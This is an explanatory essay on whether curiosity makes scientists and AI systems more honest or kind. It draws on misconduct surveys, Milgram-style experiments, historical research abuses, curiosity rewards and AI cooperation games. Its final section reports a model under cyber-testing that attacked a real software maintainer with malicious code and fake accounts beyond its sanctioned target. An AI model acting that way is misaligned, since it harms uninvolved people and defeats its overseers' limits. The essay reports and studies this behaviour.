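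PhD candidates and other junior researchers were slightly more likely than mid-career researchers to engage often in questionable practices. The gap between juniors and professors was especially large for selective citation, which 20% of juniors and 9.5% of professors did often. Inexperience and poor supervision may explain this better than dishonesty. Fraud did not clearly differ between career stages. Men reported more questionable practices than women, though not clearly more fraud.

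None of this evidence directly tests whether curious scientists are more honest. The closest measure is whether scientists endorse the ideal of working for knowledge, but a person can endorse that ideal without being curious. Nobody seems to have measured scientists' curiosity or love of their subject and compared it with their misconduct. The answer might depend on the kind of curiosity, since deprivation curiosity could lead a scientist to settle for the first result that looks right.

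### Training in research integrity

Many universities teach scientists about research integrity, and scientists seem to learn something from these courses. In 2017 Logan Watts and colleagues combined 66 studies of ethics courses in the sciences and found an average improvement of about half a standard deviation. But the studies mostly measured knowledge, attitudes and judgments about hypothetical cases, and a scientist who knows the right answer may still act differently in the laboratory.

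The evidence on conduct is much weaker. Fanelli found little sign that researchers trained to recognise misconduct are less inclined to commit it. In 2016, Ana Marušić and colleagues reviewed 31 studies for the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that evaluates medical evidence, but the studies were too poor to show whether training reduces misconduct. The most hopeful results were on plagiarism. Students seemed to plagiarise less after practical exercises, especially when teachers also used software that detects copied text, though this may be partly because they were more likely to be caught and not because their morals had improved.

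A good trial of integrity training would be hard to run because fraud is rare. If a course cut the share of scientists who commit fraud from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and all of them would have to answer honestly several years later. Some courses may therefore work even though nobody has been able to show it.

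### Scientists compared with other people

Even accurate misconduct rates could not show whether science makes people more or less honest, because we would also need to know how the same people would have behaved in other jobs. Comparing the number of detected frauds across professions doesn't work either. *Organisational scale and fraud volatility* (2026) notes that detected cases are only a small fraction of fraud against organisations. Scientists and bank clerks also face different temptations, since clerks have no research data to fabricate.

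Giving scientists and other people the same temptation avoids this problem. Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss (2024), in *The Truth-Telling of Truth-Seekers*, asked more than 1,300 scientists to toss a coin four times in private and report how often it landed tails. The scientists received 5 euros for each tail they reported. As with the Israeli soldiers' dice, nobody could tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports should average two tails.

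| Group | Average number of tails reported |
|---|---|
| Honest reports of a fair coin | 2.00 |
| 437 marine scientists, mostly European and North American | 2.32 |
| 864 scientists from many countries and fields | about 2.37 |
| Prediction from experiments with other people | 2.44 |

The prediction comes from *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, Johannes Abeler and colleagues' meta-analysis of 72 experiments, which found that people lie less than economists had assumed. Scientists seem to have lied slightly less than the participants in those experiments, but the difference is barely larger than the margin of error. The difference may also arise because many of the earlier experiments included students, who lie more than other adults. When economists phoned a random sample of Germans at home and asked them to toss a coin for money, the answers were close to what honest people would report. So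 scientists are clearly not much more honest than everyone else, and they may be no more honest.

Drupp and colleagues also tested whether thinking about their profession makes scientists more honest. Before the coin tosses, some scientists answered questions about their work, such as where they last went for a conference, and others answered similar questions about their private lives. Earlier research had found that bankers became less honest when reminded of their jobs, though a later study could not clearly confirm this. Marine scientists who had thought about work reported 2.24 tails on average, compared with 2.41 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

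In the larger, worldwide experiment, the reminder made no difference overall (2.38 and 2.35). North American scientists reported fewer tails after thinking about work, but southern European scientists reported more. Drupp and colleagues suggest that academic culture varies between regions. However, they compared 11 regions, so one or two such differences could be due to chance, and many earlier findings about subtle reminders have failed to replicate.

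The scientists' country seemed to matter more than the reminder. Across 19 countries, scientists reported fewer tails where the public had been more likely to return lost wallets in another experiment (a correlation of about −0.5). With so few countries, the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to strong. If the correlation is real, how honest scientists are depends largely on the society they live in.

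Scientists in the worldwide experiment who saw their profession as made up of honest, unbiased seekers of truth reported fewer tails. This might mean that people who value truth-seeking are more honest. But liars tend to think that others lie, so the result may only show that people judge their colleagues by themselves.

### Dishonest work and unkindness

Scientific misconduct can hurt people. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a paper, since retracted, that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and children died in measles outbreaks after some parents stopped vaccinating. But a biologist who deletes an inconvenient data point from a yeast study may harm nobody she will ever meet, and she may do it to save the job of a student she likes. Scientists can also report their results honestly while harming the people they study.

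The coin experiment offers a little evidence that honesty and generosity go together. At the end, the marine scientists could donate part of their earnings to Doctors Without Borders. Those who had reported more tails tended to give a smaller share (correlation −0.17). Those who had reported no tails gave 94% of their earnings on average, and those who had reported four gave 52%.

The pattern reverses when donations are measured in euros. People who had reported four tails gave about 17 euros and those who had reported none gave about 11, because the first group had more to give. A patient who needs treatment benefits more from the larger donation, even if some of the donors lied to get the money. Chance would account for about half of the reports of four tails, so many of these donors had been lucky.

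## Harm done for the sake of science

One worry is that people who value knowledge may care about it more than about whoever gets hurt in the search for it. The psychological evidence comes mostly from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and later imitations of them. The historical evidence comes from cases in which researchers badly harmed the people they were studying.

### Milgram's volunteers

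Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men for what he said was a study of memory and learning at Yale University. Each volunteer met a mild-mannered accountant who was secretly working for Milgram, and a rigged draw always made the volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter, played by a biology teacher in a grey coat, explained that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects human learning. He told the volunteer to give the learner an electric shock for every mistake in a word test, each 15 volts stronger than the last, up to 450 volts.

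The shocks were fake, but the learner, strapped to a chair in the next room, pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then fell silent. Whenever a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." All 40 men went to at least 300 volts, and 26 (65%) continued to 450. Yale psychology students had predicted, on average, that about 1% would go that far.

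Milgram thought that people who obey an authority stop feeling responsible and lose sight of what they are doing. In *Working Toward the Experimenter*, Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012) argue instead that the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and the scientific community he represented. If this explanation, known as engaged followership, is right, the volunteers were willing to hurt someone partly because they thought science mattered.

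Some of Milgram's results support it. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, point out that obedience ranged from 0% to 100% across versions of the experiment. It was highest in the versions that outside observers thought would make people identify with the experimenter. Volunteers also nearly always refused when they heard the fourth phrase the experimenter used to urge them on, the only one that is plainly an order. They had already resisted three times by then, which could explain the refusals, but the order also worked worst in a later experiment where different people heard different phrases.

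The setting provides weaker support. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) note in *Engaged followership and toxic science* that full obedience was 48% when Milgram used commercial premises in Bridgeport instead of a Yale laboratory. With 40 people in each version, the drop from 65% at Yale could easily be chance. Obedience fell to 20% when the man giving the instructions had no academic affiliation, but he seemed to be another volunteer, so he lacked any authority, not only scientific authority.

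A simple model helps to separate the possible motives. Suppose that a person goes on hurting someone if

$$K + M + C > w\,p\,H$$

Here K is how much the person values the knowledge itself, M is the good they expect it to do for others, and C is the discomfort of refusing. H is the harm to the victim, p is how likely the person thinks it is that the harm is real, and w is how much they care about the victim. Only K measures love of knowledge, so someone with a low p or a high C may go to 450 volts without caring about science.

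### Hard and soft science

Birney and colleagues tried to raise K by making a study seem more scientific. They asked people to choose a negative word, such as "stupid" or "cruel", for each of 30 photographs of groups. The photographs began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park, so the task became more and more unpleasant. Participants could stop whenever they liked. Some thought they were contributing to neuroscience, and others to social science, which people tend to regard as "softer".

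| Participants | Extra photographs described for neuroscience | p |
|---|---|---|
| 198 postgraduate students | 4.7 | less than 0.001 |
| 396 people online who understood the task | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| All 520 people in that online study | practically none | 0.98 |
| 382 people online in December 2020 | no clear difference | 0.56 |

The effect shrank or disappeared in the larger studies. In the first online study, Birney and colleagues excluded 124 people whose comments didn't show that they had understood the instructions. This was reasonable, and the person who judged the comments didn't know which group anyone was in, but the result depends on the exclusion. Birney and colleagues suggest that there was no effect in December 2020 because the COVID-19 pandemic had made social science seem as important as neuroscience, but the effect may never have existed.

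They then ran a fourth study to check the pandemic explanation. If it was right, people who thought the study was more scientific should have continued for longer, whatever the science was called. Among 306 people, the correlation between the two was 0.01. Birney and colleagues emphasise that people who thought the study was more scientific also trusted the researchers more and disliked the task less, and that people with these attitudes continued for longer. But if these attitudes kept people going, something else about seeing the study as scientific must have made them stop sooner, because the overall correlation was practically zero. People also answered these questions after they had finished, so those who had insulted the family in the park had a reason to decide that the study was worthwhile.

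Even a clear result would have shown little about cruelty, because the people in the photographs would never learn what anyone had called them.

### What the volunteers gave as their reasons

Milgram's experimenter recorded interviews with the volunteers straight after the experiment. Hollander and Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing trust*, analysed 91 of these interviews, 46 of them with people who had gone all the way to 450 volts. Their later article, *Explaining Milgram*, reports that 72% of these 46 said at least once that the learner wasn't really being harmed, and 59% that they were following instructions. Only 24% mentioned the importance of the experiment. The words "science" and "scientific" came up in just six of the 91 interviews, according to Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*.

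Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, replied that the interviews put people on the defensive. A man who has just been asked why he kept shocking a stranger will probably talk about the stranger rather than the value of research. They also argued that trusting the experimenter to keep everyone safe is itself a sign of identifying with him. Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, were not persuaded and concluded that engaged followership is only one of several explanations.

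The point about defensiveness is fair. The point about trust is less convincing, because people can trust someone without sharing his cause, as airline passengers trust a pilot. In the model, trust lowers p, the chance that the harm is real, and leaves K unchanged. Trust explains how decent people can do harm in a laboratory, but it isn't evidence that they wanted knowledge badly enough to hurt someone for it.

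It is uncertain whether the volunteers believed at the time that the shocks were real. On average, they rated the last shocks 13.4 on a 14-point scale of painfulness, and Milgram reported that nearly all were convinced. In a questionnaire he sent out later, about 56% said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% said they had thought he probably was. So most thought they were hurting him, though many seem to have assumed he would recover.

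Recordings of the sessions also give reason to doubt that the volunteers were strongly committed to science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 tapes. For each shock, the teacher had to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient volunteers followed this procedure throughout, and they broke it in 48% of their shock sequences. Most often they read the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it, which made the memory test worthless.

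People who eventually refused broke the procedure less often, in 31% of the sequences they completed. They may not have cared more about the science, though, because mistakes became more common as the learner's protests grew louder, and people who quit early missed much of that stage. The obedient volunteers may also have been too upset to concentrate. But someone who was hurting the learner in order to study memory would have had good reason to make sure he could hear the question.

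Valuing science may even have made people gentler in one version of Milgram's experiment. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner*, repeated the experiment in virtual reality and varied how strongly people identified with the science. Those who identified with it more helped the learner more and hesitated more before pressing the shock button. People can also be just as obedient with no science involved. On a French game show with a similar set-up, 80% of participants gave the maximum shock, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*.

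Belief in science therefore seems to have influenced a minority of Milgram's volunteers, probably alongside other motives. Milgram himself may be a better example of someone doing harm for the sake of science. He watched men sweat, tremble and dig their fingernails into their flesh, and he had to stop one session because a volunteer's nervous laughter had turned into a violent seizure. He then tested more than 600 other people. When the psychologist Diana Baumrind objected to these "indignities", Milgram answered with a survey in which most volunteers said they were glad to have taken part. He wanted to understand how ordinary people could help carry out a genocide, which is an important question, but he was also a young scientist trying to establish his career.

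### Poisoning a fish

In 2021 the French psychologists Laurent Bègue and Kevin Vezirian published *Sacrificing animals in the name of scientific authority*, a version of Milgram's experiment with an animal victim. They describe it in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Participants saw a robotic fish about 20 inches long swimming in a tank across the room, and they thought it was alive. Their task was to press 12 buttons, each of which made a motorised syringe inject another dose of a drug into the water. The drug was supposed to improve learning and so help research on Alzheimer's disease.

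Bègue and Vezirian told participants that higher doses would be painful and then deadly. Labels under the buttons gave the chance that the fish would die, which was 0% at the first dose, 33% at the third, 50% at the sixth, 75% at the ninth and 100% at the twelfth. A screen showed the fish's heartbeat, and sounds signalled distress. If participants hesitated, a research assistant asked them to carry on.

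In the first study, 55% of the 151 participants gave all 12 doses and 23% refused to start, according to Faunalytics' *Scientific Authority Increases Support For Animal Experimentation*. People who gave more doses were more satisfied with the experiment afterwards, possibly because some of them wanted to feel that the fish's death had served a purpose.

The second study tested whether a good opinion of science makes people more willing to keep giving doses. Before meeting the fish, half of the 150 participants wrote down three important things about science, what they liked about it and what they had in common with scientists. The other half wrote down three problems with science, what they disliked about it and how they differed from scientists. Overall, 44.5% gave all 12 doses and 28% gave none. Those who praised science gave significantly more doses than those who criticised it.

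The difference was probably at least about 1.7 doses, the smallest that would be significant in an ordinary test with about 75 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 5.3 doses. That standard deviation is an estimate based on the shares of people who gave no doses, some or all of them. A few minutes of writing therefore seem to have had a noticeable effect, although studies of this size tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

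There was no neutral group, so the difference could have arisen because praising science made people harsher or because criticising it made them gentler. In the first study, participants wrote nothing about science beforehand, and 55% of them killed the fish. That is about 10 points above the average for the second study, in which half the people had praised science. The gap is within the 11-point margin of error and the participants were different people, but the comparison favours the idea that doubts about science held people back.

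Some participants may have guessed that the fish was a robot, and they would have had no reason to stop. This could inflate the 55% and the 44.5%. It is less likely to explain the difference between the two writing groups, because Bègue and Vezirian assigned participants at random and each group should have had about the same number of doubters.

The larger problem is that the experiment promised a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. A woman whose father no longer recognises her might inject all 12 doses out of love for him, with no interest in how fish learn. In the model, she has a high M, and so does anyone who had just written that science is important because it produces vaccines. The experiment therefore can't separate people who value knowledge from people who value cures. A better test would offer half the participants a treatment and the other half a fact with no practical use, such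 as how long fish remember a shape. If many people killed the fish for the useless fact, that would be good evidence that the wish to know can itself lead to harm.

Attitudes to the victim also mattered. People gave more doses if they were comfortable with hierarchy between social groups or thought humans more valuable than other species. Meat eaters were more likely than vegetarians to kill the fish.

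### Surveys about animal experiments

Bègue and Vezirian also used surveys to see whether the pattern holds outside the laboratory. First-year students in medicine and pharmacy had a more positive view of science than those in physiotherapy and midwifery, and supported animal experiments more. This difference probably reflects who chooses to study medicine, since first-year students have barely begun their training. Faunalytics suggests instead that deeper involvement in science may make people accept such experiments.

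Data on more than 31,000 Europeans gave the same result. People with a better opinion of science were more likely to support animal experiments, even after adjusting for age, sex, politics and religion. In another survey of 1,598 people, those who thought well of science were also more likely to agree that harming some individuals can be right if it helps others enough. M therefore seems more important than K, because people who accept that principle are weighing one creature's suffering against another's and may care about many patients.

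Ruiz-Sancho, Saez-Atxukarro and colleagues (2026), in *How University Students Evaluate the Use of Laboratory Animals*, also found that Spanish science students were more supportive of using laboratory animals than other students were. The closest thing to evidence about knowledge itself is *Learning dispositions as a lens for teaching socioscientific issues*, a survey of 503 biology students. Students who favoured an experiment mostly cited knowledge as their reason, and less often ethics or the conditions of the experiment. This presumably included knowledge of how to treat a disease, so even here the two motives are hard to separate.

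People may also protect their good opinion of science by thinking less of the animals used in experiments. Vezirian, Bastian and Bègue-Shankland (2024) conclude in *People believe lab animals have less mental capacity than other animals* that people cope with the suffering of laboratory animals by denying that the animals have much of an inner life.

### Dachau, Tuskegee and Guatemala

Researchers have devalued human victims too. In 1942 and 1943, the SS doctor Sigmund Rascher put prisoners at the Dachau concentration camp in a low-pressure chamber, and he and his colleagues put others in tanks of ice water. The German air force wanted to know how long its airmen could survive at high altitude or in the North Sea. According to evidence at the Doctors' Trial in Nuremberg after the war, 70 to 80 of about 200 prisoners died in the pressure experiments, and 80 to 90 of about 300 died in the freezing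 experiments.

Rascher is a poor example of curiosity leading to harm, because he wanted a university post and the favour of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who supplied the prisoners. The American surgeon Robert Berger re-examined the freezing experiments in 1990 and found them so badly run and inconsistent that he suspected Rascher of inventing some of the results.

The German neuropathologist Julius Hallervorden seems to have been much more interested in his subject. During the war he collected hundreds of brains, many of them from disabled people murdered in the Nazi "euthanasia" programme. Leo Alexander, an American army doctor who questioned him in 1945, reported that Hallervorden had told the organisers that if they were going to kill all those people, they should at least keep the brains, and that he recalled "wonderful material" among them. Hallervorden had not ordered the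 killings, and he may have learned a good deal from the brains. But his interest in them did not help the victims, just as specialists' interest in great auk specimens did not help the living birds.

In the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, officials of the US Public Health Service followed about 400 black men in Alabama who had syphilis, and about 200 who didn't, to see what the disease does when nobody treats it. They could have treated the disease, but instead they told the men that they were being treated for "bad blood" and presented painful spinal taps as a free therapy. Penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s, but they withheld it and continued the study until 1972. In 1973, the government's own advisory panel judged that the study had been unethical from the start.

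One of the doctors, Oliver Wenger, wrote to a colleague in 1933 that they had no further interest in the patients "until they die", because the study depended on autopsies. This scientific interest was real and lasted for 40 years. But racism shaped the research question, since the doctors expected syphilis to affect black and white people differently. Racism also affected whom they were willing to leave untreated. For others it was mainly a job. Birney and colleagues quote John Heller, who directed the Public Health Service's venereal disease division, as saying that some of those involved "merely followed orders" while "others worked for the glory of science".

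Comparing how the same researchers treated different people is the clearest way to tell whether harm came from curiosity or from contempt. In 1943 and 1944, Public Health Service doctors tried to infect prisoners in Terre Haute, Indiana, with gonorrhoea to test ways of preventing it. They explained the risks and used only volunteers. Between 1946 and 1948, several of the same doctors did similar research in Guatemala, where they exposed about 1,300 prisoners, soldiers, sex workers and psychiatric patients to syphilis, gonorrhoea or another infection without asking for their consent. An American presidential commission published the details in 2011 and drew attention to this contrast.

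These doctors were presumably about as curious in Guatemala as they had been in Indiana, so in the model K stayed the same, while w, their concern for the people they infected, was apparently much lower. Fear of trouble may also have mattered, because an American prisoner could complain to a lawyer or a newspaper more easily than a patient in a Guatemalan asylum. In either case, curiosity gave the doctors a reason to infect people but did not determine how they went about it. If w is zero, even slight curiosity is enough to justify any harm, which is the fear behind the argument that a curious AI might experiment on people.

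These cases prove that the same person can be a careful, patient investigator and cruel, so curiosity doesn't guarantee kindness. They can't show how often this happens, because historians and commissions pick cases for their horror. One could just as selectively pick cases that reflect well on curiosity. In 1984, for example, the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of a bacterium to find out whether it caused stomach disease.

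For a 1966 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher looked at 100 consecutive studies of human subjects that a leading journal had published in 1964, and thought that 12 of them were unethical. This is a rough measure, based on one man's judgement of one journal, and he counted wrongs far less serious than those committed at Dachau. It suggests that unethical research went well beyond a few exceptionally cruel researchers, but that most medical researchers of the time treated people acceptably.

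### Doctors who objected, and the rules that followed

Some doctors with much the same training refused to take part in such research or tried to stop it. In 1963 the cancer researcher Chester Southam wanted to see how quickly the bodies of patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn would reject live cancer cells. Three young doctors there refused to inject patients with the cells without telling them what the injections contained. Other staff gave the injections, and the three resigned. New York's medical authorities later put Southam on probation, but his colleagues subsequently elected him president of the American Association for Cancer Research.

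Irwin Schatz, a heart specialist in Detroit, read an article on the Tuskegee study and wrote to its authors in 1965 to say he was shocked. One of them noted that it was the first such letter and that she did not plan to answer it. Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, began complaining in 1966. In 1969 officials called a meeting of experts, nearly all doctors, who decided that the study should continue. It ended only after Buxtun gave his documents to a journalist and newspapers published the story in 1972.

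The experts at that meeting knew far more about syphilis than Buxtun did. He was not a doctor, but he had read about the Nuremberg trials and thought the two cases were alike.

Rules on consent existed before these abuses. Prussia issued one in 1900, after a professor had injected women, without their knowledge, with serum from syphilis patients. In 1931 the German government published detailed guidelines that required consent for experiments, but doctors at Dachau still experimented on prisoners without it. In 1947 the judges at the Doctors' Trial convicted 16 of the 23 defendants and set out ten principles, now known as the Nuremberg Code. Under the Code, researchers must have each person's voluntary consent and must let participants stop if they feel unable to go on, whereas Milgram's experimenter told participants they had no choice but to continue. Researchers should also base experiments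 on humans on earlier results from animals, so better protection for people has meant more experiments on animals, which can't consent.

Many American doctors seem to have thought the Code was meant for Nazis and had little bearing on their own work. The World Medical Association adopted its own principles in the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. After Tuskegee, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which requires a committee to approve federally funded research on human subjects before it begins. The law also set up a commission, whose Belmont Report (1979) added that researchers should not choose people as subjects merely because they are poor, sick or easy to reach.

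Beecher had put less faith in formal consent, because patients will agree to almost anything that a doctor they trust suggests. He thought an "intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate, responsible" investigator was the better safeguard. Although Wenger and Southam were certainly informed and probably intelligent, Congress chose to have someone other than the investigator check the research.

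## Curiosity, capability and conduct in AI systems

People who volunteer for experiments, or run them, always have motives besides curiosity, such as ambition or a dislike of making a fuss. Engineers can separate curiosity from these motives by building an agent that earns reward only for finding things out.

### A reward for surprise

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually takes more of those that earn reward, which is a number its designers define. In a video game the obvious reward is the score, but some games give points so rarely that a program acting at random never earns any. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore rewarded their agent for being surprised. The agent summarises what it sees as a list of numbers, φ, and predicts what the list will be after its next action. Its curiosity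 reward at step t is

$$r_t^i = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ is the predicted list, $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the actual one, and η is a constant that sets the size of the reward. The squared double bars mean that the errors are squared and added up.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, instead of the actual 288, and η is 1. The agent opens a door for the first time, predicts (0.2, 0.5) and sees (0.8, 0.1). Its errors are 0.6 and 0.4, so its reward is half the sum of their squares (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.26. After some practice it predicts (0.7, 0.2) and its reward is only 0.01. Opening the door now brings so little reward that the agent does better by going somewhere new.

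An agent rewarded only for curiosity got through a good part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it earned no direct reward for either. Pathak and colleagues suggested that it learned to do so because an agent that dies early sees little of the game.

Random noise can trap such an agent. For example, a television might show static on a screen of 42 by 42 pixels, each randomly black (0) or white (1). If the agent has to predict every pixel, its best prediction is 0.5 everywhere, which is wrong by 0.5 for all 1,764 pixels. It then receives a reward of 220.5 at every step, however long it watches. Leaves moving in the wind cause the same problem.

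To solve this, Pathak and colleagues had the agent learn its summary by guessing, from what it saw before and after each step, which action it had taken. Leaves don't help it guess, so the summary tends to omit them. But this solution fails if the agent controls the noise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a maze in which the agent could switch a television to a random new picture, and the television drastically slowed its learning.

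In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed another solution: reward learning progress, meaning how much the error shrinks. The agent would earn 0.26 − 0.01 = 0.25 for practising with the door and nothing for watching static, where the error never shrinks. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure such progress. An agent with this reward would also lose interest in anything it had fully understood, and Schmidhuber expects this of AIs that study life.

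Neither reward includes anyone's welfare. A frightened person and a contented one are worth the same to the agent if they are equally hard to predict, and if frightening people makes them less predictable, a reward for surprise favours frightening them. Whether a curious AI would find humans more interesting than anything else, as Musk expects, also depends on which reward it has, since an agent that seeks surprise may prefer watching television static.

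### Newer uses, and models that only sound curious

More recently, engineers have added curiosity rewards to the training of language models, usually alongside a main reward. In 2024 Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues trained a model to write prompts that would make a chatbot produce toxic text, with a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones. In 2025 Runpeng Dai and colleagues gave models a similar bonus while training them to solve mathematics problems, so that they would explore more solutions before settling on one. In both cases the main reward set the goal of the exploration, so the bonus made Hong's model better at provoking toxic text and Dai's models better at mathematics.

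A chatbot that calls a question fascinating and asks for more details may never have been rewarded for seeking out new information. Language models learn mostly by predicting text chosen by others, which trains them to reduce surprise but not to seek it out. Developers then train them towards answers that people or other models rate highly, and raters may like an interested tone. Such a model might still have acquired something like curiosity, but its tone is poor evidence of it. A better test would be whether it gives up something it was trained to achieve, such as finishing a task, to learn a fact that the task doesn't require.

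### Reasoning and cooperation in games

There is much more evidence on whether AI systems behave better when they are more capable or think for longer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used the same common-pot game as the experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 of 100 when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning.

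Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies with versions that reason before they answer. The table shows the change from the ordinary version to the reasoning one.

| Models | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the common-pot game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% to 42% | 95% to 16% | 96% to 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47% to 30% | 96% to 3% | 100% to 2% |
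| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49% to 28% | 3% to 0% | 23% to 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41% to 32% | 100% to 96% | 99% to 93% |

Li and Shirado think that models, like people, become less generous when they reason. But larger studies have found that thinking time has little or no effect on human generosity, so if reasoning does make models less generous, they differ from people.

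It is less clear that reasoning itself is the cause. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", which already favours the selfish choice. The two versions in each of the first three pairs in the table also differ in more than reasoning, because the companies trained them differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the fairest comparison because it is one model with extended thinking switched off or on. With thinking on, its cooperation fell by only 4 to 6 points, but its giving in the dictator game fell more, from 41% to 32%.

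In repeated games, reasoning models did worse as a group. After ten rounds of the common-pot game, groups of four GPT-4o players had earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players had earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by relying on their contributions. Among students at Warwick, by contrast, the abler groups cooperated more. But the students knew that another round was likely, while Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so even a clever selfish player had less reason to cooperate.

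Later studies suggest that reasoning makes models respond more to incentives, whether those favour cooperation or selfishness. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models tend to free-ride in common-pot games. One of them, o1-mini, wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) had self-interested agents play a long series of games in which they could gossip about one another. Cooperation generally rose when future rounds mattered more, especially among reasoning models, which explicitly reasoned that a good reputation would benefit them.

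*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested newer reasoning models, including Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The reasoning models responded more strongly than ordinary models to how their partner played, but the partner's emotion made no clear difference. In a game where cooperating always pays better, all the reasoning models cooperated every time, but the ordinary models did not. This looks like skill at pursuing a payoff rather than concern for the partner, as it does with able people in repeated games.

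Constant cooperation isn't clear evidence of concern for others either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of its prisoner's dilemma choices when it answered without explicit reasoning, whether its memory included none of the earlier rounds or 80 of them. It may simply have defaulted to the cooperative option.

A model also has nothing at stake in these games because it can't spend its points, whereas a student who gives away four dollars has four dollars less to spend. When a model defects, it may do so only because it interpreted the task as scoring points.

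### Differences between companies

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. The models were about equally good at games of coordination and strategy, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. This suggests that greater capability does not by itself make models more cooperative.

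Trends in cooperation differed between companies. Anthropic's small models cooperated about 40% of the time and its large ones about 70%. Google's cooperation rate rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI's fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, cooperated 48% of the time. Whether capability appears to make AI more cooperative therefore depends on which models are studied.

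The last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma is the most informative about motives, because the partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. It may value cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso notes that it may just not be inclined to work out that it can defect in the last round without retaliation.

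Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested cooperation without a conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed for their tasks, and there was no penalty for sharing it. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of what was possible, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

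Yadav and colleagues found almost no link between capability and performance (a correlation of 0.16), but with only eight models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result for o3 is more informative. When a program automatically answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. A small bonus for sharing improved the performance of models that had been withholding information.

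Withholding may not explain everything, though. On its own, o3-mini answered 95% of requests. Yet its performance fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests, possibly because the program sent more than the model could handle.

### An attack on a real person

A serious incident in July 2026 showed that a very capable model can act against a real person even when it has strong evidence that the person is real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model instead tried to get malicious code into a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment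 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

During the test, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it really believed this, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would harm someone real and was out of bounds. But when it continued its task, it attacked in every run. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25.

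Information alone did not change what the model did, but a prohibition mostly worked. Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would do harm, much as Aristotle complained that people act against their own judgment.

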